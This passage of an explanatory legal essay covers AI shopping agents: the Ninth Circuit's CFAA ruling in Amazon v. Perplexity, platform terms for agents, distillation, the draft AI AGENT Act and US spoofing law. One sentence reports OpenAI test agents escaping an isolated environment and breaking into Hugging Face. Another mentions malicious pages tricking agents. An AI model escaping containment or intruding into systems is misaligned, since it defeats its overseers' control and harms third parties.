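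Perplexity replied that Amazon had misidentified the visitor, who was a customer with permission to shop on Amazon and had chosen a browser that helped with it. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity warned in its opening brief that Amazon's reading would let platforms use a criminal law to block competing technology that their own users had installed. According to FindLaw, Perplexity also argued that Amazon cared more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security. Amazon denied this and said that it feared a "degraded shopping experience".

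Both motives could be real, but it wouldn't matter much under the CFAA which was stronger, because under Power Ventures a platform doesn't have to give a good reason for revoking permission. That was a large part of what worried Perplexity's supporters.

Several groups with no stake in Comet's sales filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The ACLU jointly filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) with the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has represented researchers who study Facebook's advertising through volunteers' browsers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The outcome matters to browser makers because every browser fetches pages by following code that its maker wrote. A broad view of when a software company "accesses" a website could therefore apply well beyond AI.

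The post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* argues that the district court judge ignored the one new feature of the dispute, that the agent acts as the user's delegate. Wu (2026) goes further and argues that courts should presume an agent has authorization if a user directs it. This presumption would settle the brother's position in favour of the account holder. It would also help anyone who can persuade account holders to hand over control, including fraudsters, so a platform would need a quick way to rebut it.

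### The appeal ruling, premise by premise

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main steps of the opinion. Its argument runs as follows.

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
2. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
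3. The user directs the tool, through a browser on the user's own computer.

It follows, the judges held, that the user accesses Amazon and Perplexity does not.

The first two premises are sound, but they rule out only the Assistant, which nobody had sued. They don't rule out Perplexity, because it is a corporation, and the definition of "whoever" that the judges cited, taken from the chapter of federal law on firearms, expressly includes corporations. Both a tool's maker and its user can act through it, so only the third premise gives a reason to choose the user over Perplexity.

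That premise combines two facts, and the judges relied on both. One is that the requests come from the user's computer. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) notes that the panel relied heavily on the lack of direct communication between Perplexity and Amazon. But this can't be enough by itself. A criminal who infects a stranger's computer and makes it break into a bank's server never contacts the bank directly either, and it would be absurd to say the stranger committed the break-in.

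Comet differs from that case because the user directs it. The user knows about the Assistant, wants it to go to Amazon and can stop it. Amazon could reply that the user only asks for a coffee grinder, while Perplexity's servers choose every click. That is true, but a navigation app chooses every turn and we still say that the driver drove to the airport. It is harder to say how much a driver could hand over before we would stop saying that.

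The judges also invoked lenity, the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's theory could criminalise ordinary people who use agents. That concern supports a narrow reading of the Act, but it doesn't obviously favour the reading they chose, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, any criminal liability for the visit falls on the user first.

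The panel's treatment of California law is thinner. McCarthy points out that the CDAFA is broader than the CFAA, and the judges acknowledged that it covers a person "causing the access", but they disposed of both claims in the same way. Perplexity's servers send the instruction that makes the browser request the next page, which sounds much like causing access. MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026) summarises the company's answer in its reply brief, which is that building a browser and responding automatically to users' prompts isn't *intentional* access. That may well be right, but it concerns Perplexity's state of mind and doesn't show that the user alone caused the visit.

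### Agents that differ from Comet

The judges limited their holding to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon on the evidence before them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) also stresses that the result depends on how Perplexity built the product.

An agent with more freedom might be told in January to keep the user's house supplied with coffee for under $30 a month, and in June open an account at a shop that the user has never heard of and that bans agents. The agent is still a tool, so the first two premises hold. The third begins to fail because the user set the goal but left the choice of shop to the agent. The CFAA also requires *intentional* access, and it is doubtful that the user intended to access this shop. If the developer didn't either, and a tool can't intend anything, then perhaps nobody has broken the Act, even if the shop had put up a clear barrier. A court might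 avoid that result by finding that the user intended whatever visits the task required, but the August opinion doesn't address the point.

Suppose the agent works like the Assistant, but its browser runs on the developer's computers, as ChatGPT Agent's does. The user gives the same order and the same grinder arrives, but the requests to the shop come directly from the developer's computers, so one of the two facts behind the third premise no longer holds. The shop could then cite Power Ventures, whose software also logged in to users' accounts, as a much closer precedent.

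The developer could argue from a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its machines instead of on a box at home. In 2008 a different appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button, not the company, made the recording. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says he uses the case to teach students how unsettled the question of who acts online still is. If courts applied the same idea to access, it wouldn't matter whose computer the browser ran on. They would have to explain why the idea didn't also apply to Power's users.

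Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, observes that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Such agents are also harder for a website to detect because their requests look like the customer's own. The safest design under the CFAA may therefore be the one that gives websites the least information about who is visiting.

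Ticketmaster v. RMG tests the argument on a much less sympathetic tool. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up seats for popular concerts faster than fans could, including those on Hannah Montana's tour in 2007. Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction that year on grounds including copyright, breach of contract and the ban on circumventing technical protections. The judge didn't base it on the CFAA because Ticketmaster hadn't put a figure on its losses.

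If the brokers ran RMG's program on their own computers, all three premises apply to RMG as well as to Perplexity. The program was a tool, and the brokers directed it. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should then have pursued only the brokers, or whether the case suggests that Amazon ought to win on other legal theories. As he understands it, RMG also routed its customers' requests through many of its own IP addresses to make blocking harder, which might be enough to make RMG the one who accessed Ticketmaster. But Goldman warns that courts would then have to examine how each developer helps its users and decide, without an established test, when that help makes the developer the one accessing the site. He expects this to be expensive and produce inconsistent results.

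Even a better-drafted access test would only identify who is visiting a site. A customer buying one grinder and a broker buying four hundred seats can both be the person who "accesses" a site, and since Van Buren the Act has provided little basis for distinguishing between them.

### What Amazon can still argue

The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including under tort law. It ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so Amazon can still offer new evidence. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, although WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that it is the first appeals court to consider the question.

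The judges said in a footnote that their decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate users' access through its terms of service. A customer whose agent shops on Amazon against those terms may therefore be breaching a contract. That alone would not violate the CFAA, because the customer has a valid account and is allowed onto the site. A customer who kept returning through an agent after Amazon had closed the account would be at much greater risk of violating it. Goldman worries that if contracts can easily bar visitors, people will become liable for doing ordinary things online without first checking each site's rules. But Goldman also recognizes that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that website owners need the law's help against hostile visitors.

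Suing customers one by one would be slow and unpopular, so Amazon has reason to look for a contract or tort claim against the developer. A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If Perplexity never agreed to Amazon's terms, Amazon might instead claim that Perplexity induced customers to break them, a tort known as interference with contract. Amazon would then have to show that the terms forbid what the customers did, and a judge may read them closely, as one did when Meta lost to Bright Data.

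European law also gives contracts a large role. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), a Dutch price-comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting use of the data by contract if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected it. The court left the contract's validity to national law. The owner of an unprotected database could therefore be freer to restrict its use than the owner of a protected one, because the directive gives lawful users of protected databases some rights that contracts cannot remove.

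Amazon has since moved in the same direction with an amended complaint against Perplexity, filed on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Perplexity's account of what its servers do was central to the August ruling, so if the accusation concerns that account and Amazon can prove it, the access question could be reopened too.

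The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the stores Muse visits. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use such details from secure storage without seeing them. In a popup, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions the customers had agreed to.

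## Terms of service that allow some agents and ban others

Amazon was relying on a contract when it told customers that Muse was violating conditions they had agreed to. Under computer-access law, a court mostly looks at whether someone had permission to enter. A contract can also include promises that can't be checked from the visit itself, such as a customer's promise not to resell what she buys. Two customers can therefore send a shop the same requests in the same order even though only one of them is breaking such a promise.

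### What the clauses require

eBay's user agreement already banned robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access when the company rewrote the clause this year. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, sets the old and new wording side by side. The new version took effect for existing users on 20 February. It adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" as examples (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots), along with "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". As before, eBay forbids all of these "except with the prior express permission of eBay".

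The old clause already banned agents that shopped without eBay's permission, although the press treated the new wording as a new ban. An agent that shows its user the order and waits for approval is still an automated means of access, so the words about human review don't exempt it.

Amazon allows agents that follow certain rules. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) defines an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. An agent must identify itself in every request by putting "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string. It must not hide that it is an agent by "mimicking the speed or pattern of human keystrokes" or by solving a CAPTCHA. The rules don't confine agents to public pages, so they can log in and buy. But an agent must stop accessing Amazon if Amazon asks it to, and Amazon may limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion".

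The same rules appear in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026), an archive copy from July. Amazon revised its conditions again in August, but the two main changes it announced concerned how disputes are settled and which law applies, according to PPC Land (2026).

PPC Land reports that Amazon has imposed similar duties on the software its merchants use since 4 March. On Amazon's seller forum, merchants asked whether "agent" covered ordinary programs that download new orders or claim reimbursements. Their confusion is understandable, because Amazon's definition for customers seems to cover even a ten-line script with no AI that checks a price every morning.

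Digiday reports that Shopify, whose software runs many brands' online shops, added a policy to its merchants' robots.txt files requiring buy-for-me agents to include a human review step. An agent that waits for its user's approval could satisfy Shopify's policy and still breach eBay's agreement.

### The evidence each clause needs

eBay knows which developers it has given permission to, because it has the agreements on file. What it may not know is whose software is visiting. A permission clause spares the platform any inquiry into motive, but it depends on identifying the visitor each time.

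To enforce a disclosure clause, Amazon has to show that a program made the visit and that the label was missing. It can check its server log for the label, but it still has to detect the automation, and a court would want better evidence than a classifier's score. Developers also have little reason to comply, since an agent that labels itself is the easiest kind to exclude. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Amazon couldn't use robots.txt against Muse, because Muse gave no name for the file to list.

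Human review is even harder to check from outside. An agent can click the "buy" button, so the click doesn't show the shop that a person reviewed the order. A confirmation in the customer's banking app is better evidence, but it shows only that she approved a payment, not that she looked at the order. The developer's logs would show whether the agent stopped and waited, but the shop doesn't have them. A clause requiring human review may still help, because reputable developers can build in the pause without anyone checking.

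Purpose clauses go furthest in restricting what happens after a visit. Amazon's license allows customers "personal and non-commercial use" of its services, but excludes resale and "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". Read literally, the last exclusion prohibits even an agent that identifies itself properly from comparing Amazon's price for a coffee grinder with another shop's.

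An older case shows that evidence of a query's purpose can come from what the sender does with the answer. Register.com, which registers internet domain names, let anyone look up who owned a name, on condition that they didn't use the answers for mass marketing. Verio, a competitor, sent automated queries every day to find new owners and then contacted them to sell its services. A single query from Verio looked like anyone else's, but its sales calls and emails showed what the queries were for. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Verio.

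A volume clause is the easiest kind for a platform to enforce, because the platform can count orders and requests in its own records, provided it can tell which accounts belong together. Neither eBay's clause nor Amazon's agent rules set a numerical limit. In a statement quoted in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay describes its rules as a way to apply "appropriate safeguards and usage limits", which suggests that it is partly worried about volume, a concern that a numerical limit would address directly.

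### What a platform can do about a breach

A platform needs almost no proof to block an agent or close an account. Amazon reserves the right to refuse service, close accounts and cancel orders as it sees fit. Pattison and colleagues note that Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access of the kind OpenClaw offers. A platform can act on a suspicion it could not prove in court, and a wrongly suspected customer may lose an account she has used for years.

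A platform suing for breach must first show that there was a contract. Customers can be bound by terms they haven't read, but American courts generally ask whether the site gave reasonably clear notice of the terms and whether the customer did something that showed agreement, such as ticking a box beside a link to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller had cancelled a man's online order for two cheap tablet computers. The site had a link to its terms at the bottom of every page, close to the buttons he pressed to check out. The Ninth Circuit held that the link was not enough to bind him, because nothing had prompted him to agree and there was no evidence that he knew of the terms.

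Someone who knows about the terms is in a weaker position. Verio argued that Register.com showed its conditions only after delivering each answer. The judges compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stand and notices the price only after biting into it. He might not owe anything the first day, but he can't come back every day, take another apple and still plead ignorance. Amazon's popup about Muse probably has the same effect, since a customer who reads it and sends Muse back to the site can hardly argue that she didn't know Amazon objected.

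Terms also change. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had only posted on its website. Amazon emailed its customers about the August revision on the day it took effect, and it treats continued use of any Amazon service as acceptance, according to TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026). An email is much better notice than an unannounced change to a web page, but a customer who never opened it might still argue that she never agreed.

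Even with a clear contract, Amazon could recover little from an ordinary customer. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and Amazon loses little when a customer's agent buys a coffee grinder. Amazon's August terms also send almost every dispute to private arbitration, with exceptions for small claims and some injunctions.

Another problem is that the customer accepts the rules, but only the developer can change the agent's user-agent string or stop it from solving CAPTCHAs. Amazon addresses its agent rules to anyone who uses, enables or causes the deployment of an agent, which is broad enough to include a developer. But the rules bind the developer only if it accepted them, and the Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity probably didn't access Amazon makes it harder to argue that Perplexity accepted them by visiting the site.

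Federal law can limit what terms of service enforce. In 2024 a judge in California held that copyright law overrode the part of X's contract claim against Bright Data that concerned copying and selling public posts. X didn't own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge thought it was trying to create a private copyright system. That reasoning is less helpful to an agent that makes purchases rather than copying content.

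### Paid queries that train a competitor

Distillation is an especially clear case of this problem for AI companies. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another, usually weaker, model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, and companies routinely use it to make small versions of their own large models.

Suppose two firms with valid accounts each pay for access to the same model and send it the same 50,000 mathematics problems. One is checking whether the model is good enough for a tutoring service. The other saves the answers to train a rival model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors, so only the second firm is in breach. The queries don't reveal the breach, because it takes place later, on computers that the model's owner can't see.

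Amazon's broader clause bars customers from using AI-generated content from its services to "develop or improve" machine learning models, whether or not those models compete with Amazon's. A student who trained a small spam filter on Amazon's AI-written review summaries would violate it.

The owner of a model can look for signs that a rival is training on its outputs, such as accounts that work through one subject after another, or hundreds of accounts that share a payment card and divide a list of questions between them. A university running a large evaluation may produce the same patterns. The rival's model may also reproduce odd phrases from the original, but those could come from the many web pages that now contain AI-written text. The most direct evidence is the rival's training data, which the owner would normally see only through a lawsuit or a leak.

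On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

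The officials are right that distillation is a standard technique, and it isn't in itself illegal, but whether it breaches a contract depends on what the customer promised. A ban on training competitors applies to a thousand answers as much as to a billion, so the scale that the agencies emphasize doesn't settle the question. Scale matters mainly as evidence and for judging how much harm a breach did.

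A contract is also easy to avoid, because a company that trains its model on answers bought from a data broker may never have accepted the terms. Closing the broker's account stops new queries but can't retrieve the answers the broker already has or has sold. If the owner then restricts all heavy users, it turns away some of its best honest customers.

### How much discretion a platform should have

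Most of these clauses leave the platform free to refuse any agent for any reason. Pattison and colleagues want to limit that freedom with three principles. Delegation means that people who may use a service themselves should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. Transparency would require agents to identify themselves and platforms to disclose what they block and why. Proportional restriction would let a platform limit agents only in response to concrete risks, by the least restrictive means that works, and only if the benefits justify the drawbacks.

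By these standards, it is reasonable for Amazon to require agents to label themselves, but unreasonable for it to reserve the right to expel any agent at will. eBay requires prior permission for every automated visit, which would be hard to defend without evidence that milder rules fail.

Pattison and colleagues consider the objection that if a streaming service may forbid a subscriber to lend her account to a friend, a shop may forbid a customer to lend hers to software. They answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent gets nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. This answer is less convincing for the agent's developer, which may charge for the service and learn from what the agent sees. They do treat an agent that also gathers training data for its developer as exceeding its authority, but the shop would need some way to detect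 this.

Platforms have a legitimate complaint that agents are expensive to serve. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent answering one user's query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor. That figure is second-hand, and much of the load that websites complain about comes from crawlers collecting training data. Even where agents do raise costs, that is a better reason for a cap or a fee than for a ban, which is why *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes rate limits instead of blocking.

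Fraud is a stronger ground for caution because the platform often pays for it before anyone knows who was at fault. The proportionality test allows restrictions based on past incidents or on safety tests that reveal a credible danger. A new agent has no record of incidents, and its developer can test it more easily than the platform can. It seems fairer to ask the developer for some evidence of safety first than to make the platform admit the agent and wait for losses.

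An agent can also do harm while being open about what it is. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. When volunteers noticed it, it identified itself as an AI, and they banned it. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could use up the time of the people who check new edits. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban as proportionate and would also let support groups and similar forums keep agents out.

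Pattison and colleagues are less sympathetic to Amazon's concern about advertising. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertisers who want to reach people browsing its store, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest grinder may ignore every advertisement. They compare agents to ad blockers, which the law allows people to use. But the law also allows a newspaper to refuse its articles to readers who block advertisements, so the comparison doesn't show that Amazon must serve agents.

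The central disagreement is whether a website's owner has the right to choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't generally require a company to help its rivals. Pattison and colleagues concede that current law is against them on this and argue for changing it. They point out that the law has long protected screen readers, which, like agents, stand between a website and its visitor. They also note that platforms tend to present themselves as neutral marketplaces when someone tries to hold them responsible for what users do.

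A platform's size should matter more in this argument than it usually does. If a small bookshop's website bans agents, its customers can shop elsewhere, and the owner may have no staff to evaluate each new agent. When a company that sells a large share of everything bought online bans them, its decision largely determines whether shopping agents are useful at all.

### Platforms that run agents of their own

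A platform's motives look more suspect when it bans other companies' agents and offers its own. eBay launched its own shopping agent in May 2025. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* reports that eBay's policy bans agents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity but permits OpenAI's, because eBay was a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator agent. CX Network adds that eBay's instructions for its shopping-cart pages ban all automated agents except Google's shopping bot, so Google is not shut out entirely.

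Amazon's position is more awkward because it reserves the right to block outside agents from its store, while its own Buy for Me feature uses AI to buy from other merchants' websites for people using Amazon's app. Morton notes that small businesses have complained that the feature used their product data without consent. Amazon has said it restricts outside agents because it doubts that they give accurate prices, delivery times and stock levels. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company is looking for ways to work with them.

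None of this proves that security is a pretext. A partner has signed a contract, can agree to testing and can compensate the platform if its agent causes losses. A platform that cared only about fraud would probably also start with a short list of partners. If eBay refused a competitor that offered to accept the same conditions as OpenAI, that would be stronger evidence of a pretext.

Pattison and colleagues draw on antitrust cases about products redesigned to exclude competitors. In 1998 an appeals court upheld a verdict against C.R. Bard, which had altered its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fitted. Under one antitrust test, conduct is allowed if it would make economic sense even without excluding rivals. Amazon could probably pass this test, because keeping out agents protects its advertising income whether or not it has an agent of its own. Protecting that income,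 which Pattison and colleagues consider a poor excuse for blocking agents, would then be a good defence in an antitrust suit. If Congress wants large platforms to admit competing agents, it will probably have to pass a law that requires it.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which he released as a discussion draft on 29 June, would give users of the largest platforms a right to appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings "on the same terms as a user". It would cover consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. These platforms would have to maintain an interface that agents can use on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

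Before using that interface, an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. This would include a person who runs an agent only for herself, because the draft counts her as a provider. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, with an evaluation within 180 days. It could later remove providers that broke the rules from the register.

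The agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee. It could not favour itself at the user's expense, use her data for advertising or hand her authority to another company's agent without her specific consent. It would have to keep records of what it did and show them to her on request. Neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive these duties.

To protect themselves, platforms could still set thresholds for the number and type of requests and charge for use above them, in proportion to cost and risk. They could also turn away agents that are unregistered or that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and could set security standards. A platform that refused an agent under those standards would have to explain the refusal to the provider and the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal. A platform with its own competing agent would have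 to offer others a functionally equivalent interface.

In effect, the draft would replace eBay's kind of clause with public registration on platforms above the threshold, while leaving many purpose and volume rules in place. Agents would get no more access than their users have, so a limit of two consoles per household would still apply, and a ban on resale or on training competing models presumably would too. But the shop would be no better at detecting resale, because the agent's records would go to the user, who could have them deleted.

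Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. That day, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident in support of his proposals, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The incident can also support the platforms' position, because they would have to secure every interface they were required to open to agents.

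The firm identifies two large gaps in the bill. It doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands its user or a malicious page tricks the agent. It also doesn't cover agents that control the user's own browser, as Comet does, because it assumes that agents will use a separate access channel. A developer who dislikes the duties attached to that channel might keep using the one for customers, and after the Ninth Circuit's August ruling the CFAA may not prevent this.

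According to the U.S. Senate's record, Warner is the bill's only sponsor, and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

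## Intent as the dividing line: the law of spoofing

A futures exchange already has much of the information about its traders that Senator Warner's bill would give a platform about its visitors. But the exchange's log doesn't record why a trader placed an order, and in US futures markets that reason can determine whether the order was ordinary trading or a crime.

### The order book and its many cancellations

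A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as copper or crude oil, on a later date at a price fixed now. Traders send the exchange bids (orders to buy) and offers (orders to sell), and the order book lists the orders that nobody has accepted yet. This invented order book is for a contract that trades at about $100.

| Price | Contracts bid for | Contracts on offer |
|---|---|---|
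| $102 | | 40 |
| $101 | | 25 |
| $100 | 30 | |
| $99 | 45 | |

The highest bid is below the lowest offer, so no trade happens until someone accepts the other side's price. A seller in a hurry can sell to the bidders at $100, while a patient one can add an offer at $101 and wait. In many markets, orders at the same price are filled in the order they arrived. Anyone who now bids $99 has 75 contracts ahead of them, 30 at $100 and 45 at $99.

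Traders can see the quantities in the book but not who placed the orders. Many traders compare the two sides of the book and expect the price to rise if bids far outnumber offers, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, filed against Logista Advisors, an energy trading firm. In the table the sides are almost even, at 75 to 65. A new bid for 500 contracts at $99 makes that 575 to 65. Programs that track the balance may start buying, even though the new bid is at the back of the queue and may never trade.

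Honest traders cancel most of their orders too. A market maker, a firm that profits by buying at slightly lower prices than it sells at, might bid $100 and offer $101 all day. When the price of a related contract drops, the firm's $100 bid is too high, and faster traders will sell to it at that price unless it cancels within milliseconds. Another trader who needs ten contracts might bid for all ten on each of two exchanges and cancel one bid as soon as the other succeeds. Michael Coscia, whose case became the leading one on spoofing, told an appeals court that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders.

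### A crime that is complete when the order is placed

In 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition doesn't include size, speed, profit or any effect on the price. A trader breaks the law as soon as she places an order with that intent, but not if she places a bid in earnest and changes her mind ten milliseconds later.

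The CFTC explained its reading of the law in 2013 guidance, which a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois later quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*. Under that reading, the trader must intend to cancel, and recklessness isn't enough. A single order can be a violation. Cancelling is lawful if it is part of a good-faith attempt to trade, but a partial fill doesn't automatically make an order lawful if the trader meant to cancel all of it.

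### Two-thirds of a second in copper

Coscia ran a small firm called Panther Trading. In 2011 he had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs, and for about ten weeks he used them to trade copper, oil, currencies and other futures. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of copper trading in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). The prices are in hundredths of a cent per pound, so 32755 means about $3.28.

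1. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755, which was above the market price.
2. He placed large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. Demand seemed to be growing, and he sold his five contracts at 32755.
3. He then reversed the scheme, starting with a bid for five contracts at 32750.
4. He offered a total of 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. Supply now seemed plentiful, and he bought five contracts at 32750.
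5. He immediately cancelled the large offers.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round earned roughly $62 before fees. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

The traders on the other side were mostly running programs too. An executive from the trading firm D.E. Shaw testified that its program was more likely to sell when the order book held more offers, and that it placed an offer of its own after several large offers at falling prices. A witness from another firm, Teza Technologies, said the firm had lost $10,000 in an hour.

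Coscia didn't dispute what his programs had done. He argued that every large order was real because anyone could have accepted it while it was open, and he testified that he had no preference about which of his orders traded. The jury convicted him of six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

### How prosecutors proved what Coscia intended

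The most direct evidence came from Park. He testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms.

Park also said the programs cancelled a large order after a set time (usually some milliseconds), when someone filled part of it, or when someone filled all of the small order. The partial fill is the most revealing trigger, because a trader who wants 50 contracts and has just bought five would normally leave the order open for the other 45. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia why his programs withdrew it instead, he said that was just how it was programmed. At trial he said that cancelling reduced his risk.

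The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and traded on 0.5% of them, while he placed 6,782 small orders and traded on about 52%. An ICE official testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia's average order on ICE was 39.8 contracts and his average trade was 2.5, a ratio of nearly 1,600%. For other traders the ratio was between 91% and 264%.

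Some of these figures are much better evidence than others. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 99.92% of Coscia's large orders went unfilled. If honest fast traders cancel 98% of theirs, a cancelled order is only 1.02 times as likely from Coscia as from one of them, so a single cancellation is almost useless as evidence. The speed of cancellation is better evidence, because the government's expert found that Coscia cancelled just over 97% of his large orders within a second, against just under 35% for other high-frequency traders. Thousands of such orders aren't independent pieces of evidence, though, because the same few lines of code produced them all. Together they are convincing evidence of how the program behaved, but they don't establish its purpose.

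Coscia later challenged the statistics used at his trial, as the Seventh Circuit recounts in *USA v. Michael Coscia, No. 19-2010* (2021). A trial chart had attributed to him 96% of one kind of cancellation in Brent crude oil on ICE, in which a trader cancels a large order after a small one trades on the opposite side. ICE admitted after the trial that it had miscounted, and the correct figure was 91%. The count came from a tool that flags suspicious trading. Coscia accounted for 0.066% of all 71.8 million cancellations in that market. In its own 2017 opinion, the appeals court had mistakenly described the 96% as his share of every Brent cancellation.

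He also found 1,189 traders in individual CME markets who had a wider gap than he did between the fill rates of their small and large orders. The judges were not persuaded because he had compared other traders' figures for one market with his own average across seventeen. Their criticism was fair, but it doesn't show that his gap was unusual. The judges denied him a new trial, partly because the other evidence was so strong. Without Park's testimony, the dispute over which traders to compare him with would have mattered far more.

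### Is the definition too vague?

The US Constitution doesn't allow a criminal law so vague that people can't tell what it forbids, or that officials can enforce it however they like. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was vague in both ways. The industry had no settled definition of "spoofing", and the CFTC had issued no rule explaining it. He also said that if nearly all traders cancel nearly all their orders, nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs.

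The judges replied that Congress had defined spoofing in the statute and that Coscia's conduct fell squarely within the definition. They added that the intent requirement restrains prosecutors, who can charge a trader only if they believe a jury will find that the trader meant to cancel. This last answer is weaker than the others. The requirement protects an honest trader at the verdict, but it doesn't help an investigator decide which of the many traders who cancel orders to suspect, and an honest firm may spend years and a lot of money before a verdict.

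Coscia also pointed to lawful orders that traders often expect to cancel. A fill-or-kill order cancels itself unless someone fills all of it immediately. A stop-loss order tells the exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level, which may never happen. The judges answered that traders design these orders to trade if certain events occur, whereas spoof orders are "never intended to be filled at all". They also said that a lawful trader cancels only because of something that happens after placing the order.

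Taken literally, that doesn't separate the two, because Coscia's programs also waited for something to happen before they cancelled. But the events they waited for were different. A fill-or-kill order can end in the trade its owner wants, whereas Coscia's large orders could not. If nobody accepted one, it expired within milliseconds, and if somebody accepted part of it, the program withdrew the rest. A large order traded in full only when someone took all of it before the program could react.

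### A trader who would accept a fill

The court's answer is harder to apply to a trader with mixed motives. Suppose a trader offers ten contracts at $101 in the invented order book, then bids for 500 at $99. She thinks the contracts are worth $99 and will keep any she buys. But she hopes nobody sells to her, because she placed the bid mainly to make demand look strong and help her sell the ten. She will cancel the bid if nobody accepts it within a second.

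On the Seventh Circuit's reading she is probably innocent, because she does intend to trade in some circumstances. In one sense she also intends to cancel before execution, but so does anyone who plans to withdraw an order at the end of the day if it hasn't traded, and Congress can't have meant to ban that. In a footnote, the judges stressed that Coscia intended "to always cancel" his large orders, not to cancel them in certain circumstances. In another, they discussed two earlier cases in which judges had found no deception because the bidders were willing to go through with their bids. The court distinguished those cases partly because Coscia had taken steps to avoid trading.

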